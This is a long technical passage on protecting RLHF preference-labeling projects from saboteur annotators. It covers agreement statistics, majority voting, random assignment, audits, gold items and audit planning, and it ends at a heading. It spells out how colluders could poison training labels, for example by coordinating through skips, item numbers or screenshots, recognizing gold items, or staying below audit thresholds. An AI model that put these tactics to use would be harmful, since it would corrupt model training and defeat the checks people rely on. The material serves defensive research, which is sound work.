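The right number of labels per item depends on how accurate honest annotators are, which projects usually have to infer from how often annotators agree. Early preference datasets mostly had one label per item. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, usually collected only one label per pair of summaries so that it could cover more pairs. It also gave every annotator some questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time.

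That project also provides a rare direct test of majority voting. Taking the majority label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula would give 81% if the researchers were always right and errors were independent. But the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and allowing for their inconsistency lowers the expected figure to about 78%. The formula therefore fits honest annotators fairly well in this case.

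Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed more often, at 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement.

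If annotators are equally accurate and make errors independently, 63% agreement implies that honest annotators are about 76% accurate, and 77.3% agreement implies 87%. The example's 75% accuracy on contested items is therefore close to the average in some real projects, and the 21% cutoff falls within the implied range of error rates, about 13% to 24%.

Newer datasets tend to have more labels per item, and many come with an agreement score called weighted kappa. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

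| Dataset or study | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness | 3.41 on average | Kappa of 0.465 at first, 0.706 after improvements, 0.791 after filtering |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | Kappa of 0.890 after filtering |
| Preference dataset in *Diverging Preferences* | 4 | Kappa of 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, as measured in *Diverging Preferences* | 3 to 5 | Kappa of 0.389 |

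The figures are high partly because the researchers removed some of the data. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues asked two more people to rate a response when the first three disagreed widely. They then filtered the ratings in much the same way as for HelpSteer3-Preference, and the final step removed about 10% of samples. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, reports much lower agreement, though its figure for HelpSteer2 is not directly comparable because it concerns the difference between two answers' ratings, not the ratings themselves. A project should estimate honest annotators' accuracy before any filtering, because the filtered figure would make deciding votes look much rarer than they are.

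Collecting more labels doesn't make individual annotators more consistent. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, 468 online workers rated 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320.

Asking a clearer question can help more. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. By the same calculation as before, accuracy rises from about 74% to 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. A third vote would then reduce the influence of a few attackers on the helpfulness labels, but would make little difference on the safety labels.

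### When labels are not independent

All these calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Shared instructions can break this assumption, as can a shared preference for longer answers or for whichever answer appears first. Conversation between annotators can also break it. The annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room, and a saboteur could use such a room to spread a wrong interpretation.

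The most serious threat is annotators who consult the same chatbot. Suppose half of the honest annotators copy a chatbot's choice on contested items, and the chatbot is wrong 25% of the time. Each annotator is still 75% accurate, so individual accuracy checks show no change. But the majority vote of three annotators is now wrong on 20.3% of these items, up from 15.6%. Even with no malicious annotators, this does about as much harm as 5% of annotators always choosing the wrong answer.

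A standard formula converts correlated labels into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. In the chatbot example ρ is 0.25, so three labels are worth two.

When AI models do all the labeling, a panel can be worth far fewer independent judges than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors, so telling annotators to use different chatbots would probably not restore independence.

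Wang and colleagues prohibited annotators from using AI tools for HelpSteer3-Preference but encouraged web searches. A ban is hard to enforce when people work on their own computers, but openly supplying AI suggestions can bias the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators on a subjective task shifted their answers toward a language model's suggestions, and warned that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible.

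A project can look for answers copied from chatbots by asking popular chatbots the same questions and checking whether annotators agree with each other more than the chatbots' answers would explain. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tested this check on subjective questions. Human annotators shared patterns of agreement that no language model reproduced, and the check generally worked when the researchers used the same model as the person who copied. The check was imperfect because two answers from one model remained somewhat correlated even after the researchers accounted for a third answer.

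Once several people have made the same mistake, asking another person to confirm the label may add little. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of a preference label that favors the longer of two answers. Two reviewers approve it only because they too favor longer answers. The researchers' system allows for both explanations of the agreement, that the label is right and that everyone shares a bias, and chooses the next check accordingly. It may request a new label instead of another approval, or refer the item for a final decision. Where shared bias made repeated approval unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a system that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, but a project can apply the same principle without the software by having a trusted person judge a sample of unanimous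 items before seeing their labels.

### Why long written answers cannot be put to a vote

Honest annotators write different answers to the same prompt, so a sabotaged version of the password code wouldn't stand out as the odd one out among three. Averaging the three versions or keeping their most common parts wouldn't produce working code.

A project could pay three people to write an answer and ask others to vote for the best one, but this requires more writing and reading for each example it keeps. It also favors a saboteur who writes well, because voters may prefer a clear, friendly answer with one hidden flaw to a clumsy but correct one.

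Narrow questions about a finished answer are easier to vote on. Three people can independently say whether the code scrambles each password before saving it, and the formulas above apply to their votes. But they can only vote on flaws that someone thought to ask about. To find other flaws, someone who understands the subject has to read the whole answer.

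## Assigning items at random

The error rates for majority votes are based on random assignment of annotators to items. A colluding group does far more damage if it can arrange for its members to label the same items.

With three labels per item, a lone colluder wins only if one of the two honest annotators makes a mistake, while two colluders on the same item always win. The group therefore gets the most from its labels by placing two on each item it targets.

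The example project collects 90,000 labels, three per item, and the ten colluders supply 4,500 of them. If they can choose their items, they can capture up to 2,250 items, which is 7.5% of the dataset and 15 times the target of 150. The attack is easy to organize where annotators pick tasks from a dashboard, as contractors do in the ChatGPT rating project that Cox described. One colluder finds a suitable item and tells another which one to open.

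Extra labels make this attack slightly more effective. With five labels per item, the colluders supply 7,500 labels and need three to capture an item, so they can capture up to 2,500 items. Going from three labels per item to five gives them two-thirds more labels but raises the number they need for a majority by only half.

Random assignment prevents colluders from choosing which items they label. For each item, the system draws three of the 200 annotators at random, so each annotator has a 1.5% chance of receiving a particular item.

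### Counting captured items

Nobody labels the same item twice, so the system draws annotators without replacement. Suppose m of n annotators collude and each item gets k labels. The chance that exactly j of those labels come from colluders is

C(m, j) × C(n − m, k − j) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The colluders capture the item if j is more than half of k, so the chance of a captured item is the sum of this expression over all such values of j.

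In the example, there are C(200, 3) = 1,313,400 possible trios of annotators. The ten colluders form 45 pairs, and each pair can share an item with any of 190 honest annotators, which makes 8,550 trios. Another 120 trios consist entirely of colluders. The chance that the group will capture a given item is therefore 8,670 / 1,313,400, or 0.66%, so it can expect to capture 198 of the 30,000 items.

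| Labels per item | Captured if colluders choose their items | Captured under random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 3 | up to 2,250 | 198 |
| 5 | up to 2,500 | 26 |
| 7 | up to 2,625 | 3 |

With three labels per item, random assignment removes more than nine-tenths of the captures, but the number left is still about a third over the project's target of 150. Five labels per item bring it well below the target. These counts, however, leave out deciding votes, which random assignment does not prevent. Including them brings the total for triple labeling to the 580 to 1,300 wrong labels given earlier.

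Doubling the number of colluders roughly quadruples the number of items they capture under random assignment, rather than just doubling it as when they choose their items, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the group's size. With three labels per item, eight colluders would capture about 124 items, nine about 159 and twenty about 807. A project that expects a larger group needs more labels per item or another kind of check.

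Random assignment also makes the group easier to notice. A colluder meets another colluder on only about 9% of the items they label, and on the rest both of the other annotators are honest. A group that lies on every item will lose most votes on clear items and leave a long record of disagreement.

### Where the protection fails

The 0.66% figure holds only if the pool is large and colluders can neither influence the draw nor learn its result in time to use it.

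**Small pools.** Some items need specialists. Suppose ten security experts label all 1,000 security comparisons, three to an item, and two of the experts collude. Of the 120 possible trios, 8 contain both colluders, so the pair captures 6.7% of the items. That is 67 security comparisons, when the limit for that subject was five. For two colluders in a pool of n people, the captured share is

6 / (n(n − 1))

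so doubling the pool cuts the captures to about a quarter. Twenty experts would bring the share down to 1.6%, and it takes 36 to meet the limit. Alternatively, five labels per item would make it impossible for two colluders to capture anything. They would still meet on 22% of the items, though, and would then need only one mistake from the three honest experts.

A pool of ten experts could plausibly include two colluders. If the project picked the ten at random from the 200 annotators, it would get at least two colluders about 8% of the time. A group that wants to corrupt security data will also apply to join that pool.

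A large pool can become small for part of the day. Suppose the software draws only from people who are online, and the ten colluders all work at night alongside 20 honest annotators. The colluders then capture 25% of the night's items. If they do all their work in those hours, they capture about 1,130 items, half as many as if they could choose their items freely.

**Free skipping.** Random assignment doesn't stop annotators from choosing their items if they can skip as many as they like. Colluders can agree beforehand to label only prompts that begin with certain letters, which might cover a quarter of the items, and skip the rest. They don't need to communicate while they work. Their 4,500 labels then fall on 7,500 items instead of 30,000, and they capture more than 700 items. Banning skips would lower the quality of the labels, because honest annotators sometimes need to skip, for instance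 when they don't know the subject. But each colluder skips about three items for every one they label, which is easy to see in a log.

**Visible item numbers.** A number that every annotator can see gives a group an easy way to coordinate. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, give an example of workers who want to be paid without doing the work. The payment scheme compares two workers' answers to a yes-or-no question and pays a bonus proportional to

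(1 if they agree, otherwise 0) − ab − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the shares of "yes" answers that the two workers gave on other items. The subtraction removes the agreement that one would expect from those shares alone. Workers who always answer "yes" agree every time but earn 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. If they instead answer "no" to odd-numbered items and "yes" to even-numbered ones, they still agree every time, but a and b are both one half. They earn 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 without reading anything.

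Saboteurs could use the same trick to lie only on items whose numbers end in 7. If they can also skip everything else, they supply half of all the labels on those 3,000 items and capture close to half of the items. As a remedy, Liu and Chen propose assigning different sets of items at random and shuffling the identifiers of both items and workers. This stops saboteurs from coordinating by number, but they can still recognize an item by its text.

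**Fixed teams.** Some projects might find it convenient to keep annotators in fixed teams of three, with all three members labeling the same items. If the project forms these teams at random, the expected number of captured items stays at about 198, but the actual number varies more. There is about a 62% chance that no team contains two colluders and the group captures nothing. Otherwise, it captures at least one team's entire output of 450 items. If colluders can ask to work together, they can form a majority in five teams and again capture 2,250 items. Honest teammates may also start to copy each other's habits, which makes their votes less independent.

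Colluders can send each other screenshots outside the platform to find out which items they were assigned together by chance. This doesn't increase the number of captured items, but it lets them lie only on items where they are sure to outvote the honest annotators. Each colluder would then give about 40 false labels out of 450 and answer honestly on the rest. All of the false labels would agree with the majority, so a check for disagreement wouldn't detect them. This works only if annotators can leave an item open, or change their answer, for long enough to compare screenshots.

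### Randomized assignment in peer review

Scientific conferences have faced a similar problem and have used random assignment on a large scale. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and software assigns papers by combining these bids with a measure of how well each paper matches the reviewer's own work. A dishonest reviewer can bid on a friend's paper to praise it, or on a rival's to get it rejected.

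Few people are competent to judge any given paper, so a conference can't choose reviewers purely at random. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead cap the probability of each pairing of reviewer and paper. Their algorithm first finds the probabilities that give the best expected match without exceeding the cap or anyone's workload limit. It then draws an assignment by randomly shifting probability between undecided pairings until each one is either certain or impossible. The shifts are designed so that each pairing still occurs with the probability calculated in the first step.

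The researchers tested this on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With a cap of 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible match score. They also simulated a reviewer who bids for one paper and against all others. Under the usual method, the reviewer whose work was the eighth-closest match to a paper never received it without bidding, but always received it when bidding this way. The cap limited that chance to 50%. The test shows that the cap works as designed, but nobody can measure how much cheating it prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating.

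The loss in match score may exaggerate the harm to the reviews. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied a 2021 privacy workshop with a cap of 50% and the AAAI 2022 conference, which had 8,450 papers and used a cap of 52% when assigning its senior reviewers. They estimated how much expertise reviewers would have reported under a higher cap or no cap, and found very little difference. However, reviewers rated their own expertise, which is not the same as the quality of their reviews.

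NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, first randomized its assignments in 2024. It used the algorithm from *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023), which caps the probability of each pairing and also spreads the probability over more reviewers. The organizers set the cap at 90%. According to Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), the assignment kept 98% of the match quality of the old method, and more than half of the pairings would differ across three draws. The loss was small partly because the setting was cautious, and a dishonest reviewer could still have up to a 90% chance of getting the paper they want.

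Randomizing individual reviewer-paper pairings does little to keep associates apart. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, simulated a conference with 20,000 papers. The usual method put 163 pairs of past coauthors on the same paper. The algorithm that NeurIPS used left 150, probably because people who have written together tend to suit the same papers. The number fell to 21 when the researchers penalized such pairs and people who bid on each other's papers, and changed the final draw to separate associates. Match quality was then 2.6% below the best possible.

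Jecmen and colleagues had already shown that a conference can rule out such meetings if it sorts reviewers into separate groups, such as institutions, and never puts two members of a group on the same paper. With groups of 15, this caused no loss beyond that from the cap. They separated group members because two dishonest reviewers out of three can probably overrule the honest one, and the same reasoning applies to labeling.

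Random assignment may also make it harder for colluders to trust each other. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe reviewers who recruit strangers on WhatsApp, Telegram and X to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. In their model, such a deal lasts only if each side can check that the other kept it. Under random assignment, a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid but wasn't assigned the paper. This benefit is probably smaller in labeling, where a colluder can prove how they labeled an item with a screenshot. It disappears if one person runs all ten accounts.

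Most labeling projects can randomize more thoroughly than a conference can. If all 200 annotators are competent to judge an ordinary comparison, a uniform draw doesn't reduce match quality, and each person's chance of getting a particular item is 1.5% instead of 50% or 90%. Specialist items still involve a tradeoff, because adding slightly less expert annotators to the pool makes collusion harder but also leads to more honest mistakes.

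### Why randomizing gained little in another model

In *Adversarial Task Allocation*, Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2017) found much less benefit from randomizing. In their model, a project assigns tasks to workers, and an outside attacker then disables one worker, for example by hacking their computer, so the project gets nothing from that worker's tasks. The researchers compared the best fixed division of tasks with the best random one. Randomizing gained less than 3% when all tasks had the same value, and less than 0.6% when their values differed.

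Suppose ten equally skilled workers share 100 tasks evenly. The attacker can destroy a tenth of the work. Under the best random policy in the model, the project secretly picks one worker at random to do all 100 tasks. The attacker has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which worker to target and destroying all the work, so the average loss is the same.

The damage in this model depends on how much work one person holds, so dividing the work evenly limits it. In a labeling project, the malicious people are in the pool before items are assigned, and the damage depends on which of them get the same items. An even division doesn't prevent them from sharing items. Ten colluders with 450 items each can capture 2,250 items or none, depending on how their items overlap. *Adversarial Task Assignment* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2018), a follow-up, lets the attacker disable several workers, but it too concerns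 an outsider who makes tasks fail, not workers who coordinate their votes.

In the 2017 paper, the random policy loses everything if the attacker can see the result of the draw, while the fixed division still loses only a tenth. A random draw therefore protects a labeling project only while its result is secret.

### A procedure for drawing annotators

1. Draw from everyone qualified for the item, not just from those who are online. The item can wait until the chosen people next log in.
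2. Never put people with known links on the same item. Accounts may share a payment method, a device, an office or a recruiter. If all ten colluders came through one subcontractor and the system kept that company's annotators apart, the group would capture nothing.
3. Limit how often any two people share an item. In the example, a fair draw gives two annotators 4.5 items in common on average, and fewer than one pair in a hundred shares more than ten. A limit of ten would therefore rarely get in the way. If the colluders found a way around the draw, it would hold their 45 pairs to 450 captured items instead of 2,250.
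4. Cap each person's share of the labels. If the ten colluders worked twice as fast as everyone else and nothing held them back, they would capture about 700 items instead of 198.
5. Log every skip with its reason, set a limit, and send the item back into the draw. The log should include items that an annotator opens and abandons, since these are skips under another name.
6. Keep the draw secret until the item opens. Annotators should not see a list of upcoming work or the names of the others on an item. The platform should give each person different item numbers, close items after a short time and lock each label once the annotator submits it.

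The project should also log every draw in a record that the people who manage the work cannot edit. Otherwise, an employee who can reassign items by hand could assign the colluders to the same items again, and nobody could tell afterwards that the assignment had not been random.

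## Auditing a sample of each annotator's work

Random assignment keeps colluders apart, but it doesn't stop a lone saboteur from casting deciding votes or protect items that only one person labels. Audits help in both cases because if a sample of someone's work is bad enough, the project can discard all of that person's labels, including the unchecked ones.

### How large the sample must be

Suppose an annotator corrupts a share d of their labels, and the auditor recognizes a corrupted label with probability c, the catch rate. The chance that an audit of n items finds at least one corrupted item is

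1 − (1 − dc)ⁿ

In the example project with one label per item, a 10% audit covers 15 of an annotator's 150 items. The table gives the chance that those 15 expose the annotator, and the number of items that must be audited to raise that chance to 95%.

| Share corrupted | Chance with 15 items, perfect auditor | Chance with 15 items, catch rate of one half | Items for 95%, perfect auditor | Items for 95%, catch rate of one half |
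|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 99% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 79% | 54% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 54% | 32% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 26% | 14% | 149 | 299 |

An auditor who misses half of the corrupted labels must check about twice as many items as one who catches them all. The one-half miss rate is an assumption, and a project can measure its own catch rate by planting errors.

The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large body of work. An annotator who corrupts 2% of only 150 items has three false labels, and a perfect auditor would have to check 95 items for a 95% chance of finding one, so the project might as well check everything. A 10% audit therefore works against annotators who corrupt many labels and forces the others to limit how many they corrupt.

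A group is easier to detect than one person. If ten colluders each corrupt 2% of their labels and the catch rate is one half, each has an 86% chance of escaping, but the audits have a 78% chance of exposing at least one of them. The project can then look more closely at accounts linked to that person.

### Spot-checking in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects faced the same problem earlier. SETI@home, for example, split its search for extraterrestrial signals among the computers of hundreds of thousands of strangers, any of whom could send back false results. Sarmenta analyzed a defense called spot-checking in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. The project checks each result with probability q. If it catches a false one, it bans the worker and discards everything they have submitted in the current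 batch. Checking a tenth of the results adds about 11% to the work, while voting at least doubles it.

A saboteur who lies more often does more damage if they escape but is more likely to be caught. Sarmenta showed that even a saboteur who chooses the best possible rate can't push the average share of false results above roughly

(f / (1 − f)) × 1 / (qne)

where f is the share of workers who are saboteurs, n is the number of results each worker supplies in a batch, and e is about 2.718. The best plan is to tell about 1/q lies, spread at random over the batch.

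In the example, f is 5%, q is 10% and n is 150. Each saboteur does best by submitting about ten false labels, which gives them a 37% chance of finishing uncaught, so an average of 3.7 false labels per saboteur survive. The limit on surviving false labels across the whole project is about 0.13%, or just under 40 labels, well below the target of 150. If the catch rate is one half, the limit doubles to just under 80.

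Two of the assumptions behind this result are hard to meet in a labeling project. The first is that a single false result is enough to ban someone. Honest annotators also make mistakes. If a perfect auditor checked 15 clear items from each honest annotator, it would find at least one mistake by 54% of them, or 99% if the items were contested. A project therefore has to tolerate some bad labels before it removes anyone, which lets saboteurs get away with more bad labels than the formula suggests.

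The second assumption is that banned people stay away. If saboteurs can return under a new name after every l items, Sarmenta's limit becomes roughly f/(ql). For saboteurs who change accounts every 50 items, the limit is 1%, or 300 labels, which is twice the target. Audits therefore work best when a new account is slow or expensive to get.

Sarmenta also simulated a system that combined spot-checks with voting. It collected more votes on a result until the workers' records and their agreement with each other made the result credible enough. With 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, it reached an error rate of one in a million with about three times the basic amount of work. Majority voting alone would have needed more than 32 times that amount. But the simulated saboteurs lied at random at a constant rate, so the results don't cover someone who behaves well for months or lies only about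 one subject.

### Choices in designing an audit

The simplest audit samples 10% of all finished items, regardless of who labeled them. This estimates the dataset's overall quality well, but some people get fewer checks than others. In the example, about three of the 200 annotators would have seven or fewer items checked instead of 15. Drawing exactly 15 from each person fixes this, but an annotator who learns that the auditor has already finished this month's 15 can corrupt everything that follows. It is safer to select each item independently and, once an annotator has finished the whole batch, add more checks if they had too few.

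An audit can take place before or after labels enter the dataset, but it must come before training, while the project can still discard a person's earlier work. Suppose labels instead go into training as soon as they arrive, except those an auditor catches. With a 10% audit and a perfect auditor, a saboteur who always lies gets nine false labels into training on average before the first is caught. Ten saboteurs get 90 in, compared with just under 40 if the project holds all the labels until the audits are finished. If the auditor catches only half of the false labels checked, the 90 rises to 190, which exceeds the target.

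The share of work audited can stay constant or fall with an annotator's tenure. Many projects check new annotators heavily and later check them less, which makes sense for honest annotators, whose mistakes tend to become rarer with training. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the data company Centific in which annotators marked personal information, such as passport numbers, in more than 40,000 texts. Expert reviewers examined all flagged cases in the pilot phase, 50% to 80% of disagreements in the training phase, and 10% to 15% of the data in production. The researchers attribute the final reduction to the time and cost of reviewing so many items.

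A patient saboteur can exploit such a schedule. Suppose the example project audits 20% of each person's first 50 items and 5% of the next 100, which still comes to 15 audits on average. A saboteur who labels the first 50 items honestly then faces half the usual audit rate, and the number of false labels they can expect to get through doubles from 3.7 to 7.3. If the project checks newcomers more heavily, it should add audits rather than lower the long-term rate.

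An auditor who labels items without seeing the annotator's answers can't be swayed by them, but these blind audits produce many false alarms. On contested items, an auditor who is only as accurate as an honest annotator will disagree with 75% of false labels, but also with 37.5% of an honest annotator's labels, or five or six in a sample of 15.

An auditor who inspects the given label flags fewer borderline labels as errors but is more likely to accept a false answer. Reviewers in the Centific project inspected labels in this way, choosing the best of the submitted answers and correcting it where necessary. The project then measured annotators' accuracy against the reviewed answers, so any error that a reviewer overlooked counted as correct.

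For comparisons, a project can combine blind labeling with review of the annotator's answer. The auditor first records a label without seeing the annotator's, then sees the annotator's label and reason, and explains any change of mind. The system keeps both of the auditor's answers.

### Random and targeted audits

Random audits are weak against sabotage confined to one subject. With one label per item, each annotator in the example receives about five of the 1,000 security comparisons. A saboteur who corrupts only those five has a 59% chance that a 10% audit includes none of them. If all ten colluders did this, they would corrupt 50 security labels, ten times the limit for that subject.

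If the project assigns 500 of its 3,000 audits to security, it can check half of the security comparisons and still check 8.6% of everything else. This raises the chance of auditing at least one of the saboteur's five corrupted labels from 41% to 97%. Someone who corrupts labels evenly across all subjects faces almost the same risk as before, because each annotator still has about 15 items checked.

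A project can also target its audits at suspicious behavior, such as unusually fast work or frequent disagreement with others, or let a model choose what to review. These signals are useful for finding careless annotators but less reliable against sabotage, because saboteurs who cast the deciding vote or hold most of the votes on an item end up in the majority.

Some audits must be random rather than targeted, and every item must have some chance of selection. Otherwise, anyone who works out the targeting rule knows which items are safe to corrupt. Random audits can also reveal kinds of sabotage that nobody thought to target.

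Targeting distorts estimates of the overall error rate because the audited items are no longer typical. The project can correct this by weighting each audited item by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, a security item would count as 2 and any other item as about 11.6. The correction can't account for items that had no chance of selection.

### Gold items

A gold item has a known answer, so software can score responses to it immediately, and the same item can test many people. But the project has to pay for these labels, which add nothing to its data.

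In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold items that have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary work. They found candidates by taking the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the most confident tenth. They suggest that experts then filter the candidates.

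They tested such items on 90 online annotators, alongside obvious checks such as an instruction to select the first option. For each kind of check, they compared people who got every check right with people who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on ordinary questions differed more when they were separated by the realistic gold items, so these items were better at identifying good annotators.

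That experiment concerned effort, and a saboteur may work hard. A crafty saboteur also answers honestly when the answer is nearly certain. A project worried about sabotage therefore needs some gold items on its sensitive subjects that are hard but still have a definite answer, such as the password question. Specialists from the trusted set would have to write or check these items.

Liu and colleagues also showed why adding gold items helps less than you would expect from ordinary statistics. In their model, annotators receive a bonus if they score well enough on the gold items to pass a test. If their effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold items n. But as the test becomes more accurate, annotators can safely reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. The randomness then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n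 log n), so four times as many items cut it by slightly more than half. The model describes people who want to save effort, but a saboteur has the same reason to stay just above a known pass mark.

The other weakness of gold items is repetition. Many annotators see each gold item, while only a few see each ordinary one, so annotators who pool notes can identify the gold items. Checco, Bates and Demartini described this problem in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) and studied it further in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). They simulated collusion using the records of two real labeling jobs. In the larger job, with 230 workers and 4.3% gold items, workers who shared information could skip about half of the questions and still stay above the 70% accuracy needed to keep working. In some versions of the smaller job, they could skip four out of five questions.

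These simulations assumed that every worker was colluding. According to Checco and colleagues, if only 10% collude, they save negligible time because they see too few repeats. The example project has a smaller share, 5%. Suppose it uses 100 gold items, shows 15 to each annotator and collects three labels for each ordinary item. About 30 people then see each gold item. Any item that four colluders have seen must be gold, because only three people label each ordinary item, but four colluders see only about five of the 100 gold items. The group learns more if the project keeps using the same gold items for months.

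One remedy, showing the least-used gold item first, made no significant difference in the simulations. Another, increasing the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4%, would have added about 54% to the cost of the job. Checco and colleagues thought keeping workers for longer was more promising, because fewer newcomers means fewer entrance tests and less repetition of gold items. Gold items that differ every time would be ideal, but they take careful design.

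Checco and colleagues also gave real workers a tool that marked the gold items. Workers spent more time on the marked items, but their accuracy on the unmarked items did not fall. Most people apparently don't use such knowledge to cheat, although the researchers had supplied the tool themselves and the workers had no reason to sabotage the task.

A designer should also avoid more obvious giveaways, such as showing gold items at a fixed rate (one per page, for example) or formatting them differently. The platform also shouldn't tell people immediately when they miss a gold item, as the one in this experiment did.

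The most thorough solution is to choose the test items after the annotators have finished. The project draws ordinary items at random and has trusted people label them without seeing the annotators' labels. Annotators can't recognize the test items because nothing distinguishes them from other items during labeling. If each item has three labels, each trusted answer can be used to check three annotators, so 1,000 trusted answers provide an average of 15 checks for each of the 200 annotators. The results arrive later than with gold items, but this doesn't matter if the project holds all labels until the checks are complete.

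### Planning for an attacker who knows the policy

Annotators learn from experience and from each other which work gets checked. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose planning audits as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a policy and an attacker who has observed it chooses the most rewarding target. If the policy is random, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of each draw. Airport police in Los Angeles and the US Coast Guard have used such models to plan patrols.

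The standard model gives each target four values: the attacker's payoff and the defender's payoff, each with and without protection. For audits, the attacker's side leads to a simple rule. If an undetected false label is worth g to the attacker and getting caught costs them b, then with a perfect auditor an attack stops paying once the chance of an audit reaches

g / (g + b)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false security label is worth 5 to the attacker, any other false label is worth 1, and losing the account is a loss of 10. The project then needs to audit 5/15, or a third, of security items and 1/11 of the others. That is about 2,970 audits, just within its budget of 3,000. If it spread all 3,000 audits evenly, an attack on a security item would be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10, or 3.5, while an attack on any other item would lose 0.1, so the attacker would concentrate on security items.

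Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker observes the policy but acknowledge that full knowledge is unrealistic. They argue that a policy that withstands a partial leak should also work against an attacker who knows less. They want audits to be random because even limited leaks can help attackers exploit a predictable pattern. They also want audits to focus on the labels that most influence the model and on annotators who behave unusually.

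The paper proposes a method but reports no experiments on labeling. The method has succeeded in physical security, where it is easier to say what a target is worth. In a labeling project, someone would have to estimate how much each false label changes the finished model. Kim and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with collusion, changes in the data over time, and audits that annotators can partly observe. The standard game also assumes that the attacker strikes a single target, whereas a saboteur can corrupt many labels and loses the account only once.

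The result also depends heavily on how much the attacker loses by getting caught. If a banned attacker can easily open another account, that loss might be 2 instead of 10, and the project would have to audit 71% of security items and a third of the rest, about 10,400 items in all. Making accounts harder to replace could therefore save more work than any improvement in how the project chooses what to audit.

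## Telling sabotage from honest error

Most of the wrong labels an audit finds come from honest annotators. In the example project, honest annotators mislabel 5% of clear items and 25% of contested ones. If a quarter of the items are clear, their overall error rate is 20%, or about 30 of the 150 labels each person supplies when the project collects one label per item.

A careful saboteur adds few errors to the honest ones. Suppose an annotator deliberately mislabels 6.25% of items, picked at random, and labels the rest honestly. That makes about nine deliberately false labels in 150, close to the ten that work best against a 10% audit in Sarmenta's analysis. The annotator's error rate rises from 20% to 25%.

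A single wrong label is therefore weak evidence of sabotage. With ten malicious annotators among 200, any given annotator has a 5% chance of being malicious. If all ten behave like this saboteur, one wrong label on a contested item raises that chance to 5.9%, and one on a clear item raises it to 10.3%.

### How many items a fair test needs

A project can instead count a person's errors and ask whether there are too many for an honest annotator. The number of items it must check is about

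n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the honest error rate and p₁ is the rate the project wants to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of honest annotators, and setting z₂ to 1.282 detects 90% of the people whose error rate is p₁. To separate 25% from 20%, the project must check 589 items per person.

Each annotator has labeled only 150 items. Even if a trusted person checked all of them, the test would detect fewer than half of these saboteurs. An audit of 15 items is almost useless, because a rule that flags anyone with six or more errors would flag 15% of the saboteurs and 6% of the honest annotators. At $4 each, 589 checks would cost $2,356, while the project pays the annotator $300 for all 150 labels.

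The required sample shrinks quickly as the saboteur's error rate rises. It takes 156 items to detect an error rate of 30% and 42 to detect one of 40%. But these figures are correct only if the auditor is always right. If the auditor is independently wrong on 20% of items, honest annotators disagree with the auditor 32% of the time and the careful saboteur 35% of the time. Telling them apart then takes about 2,100 items.

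### Who gets accused

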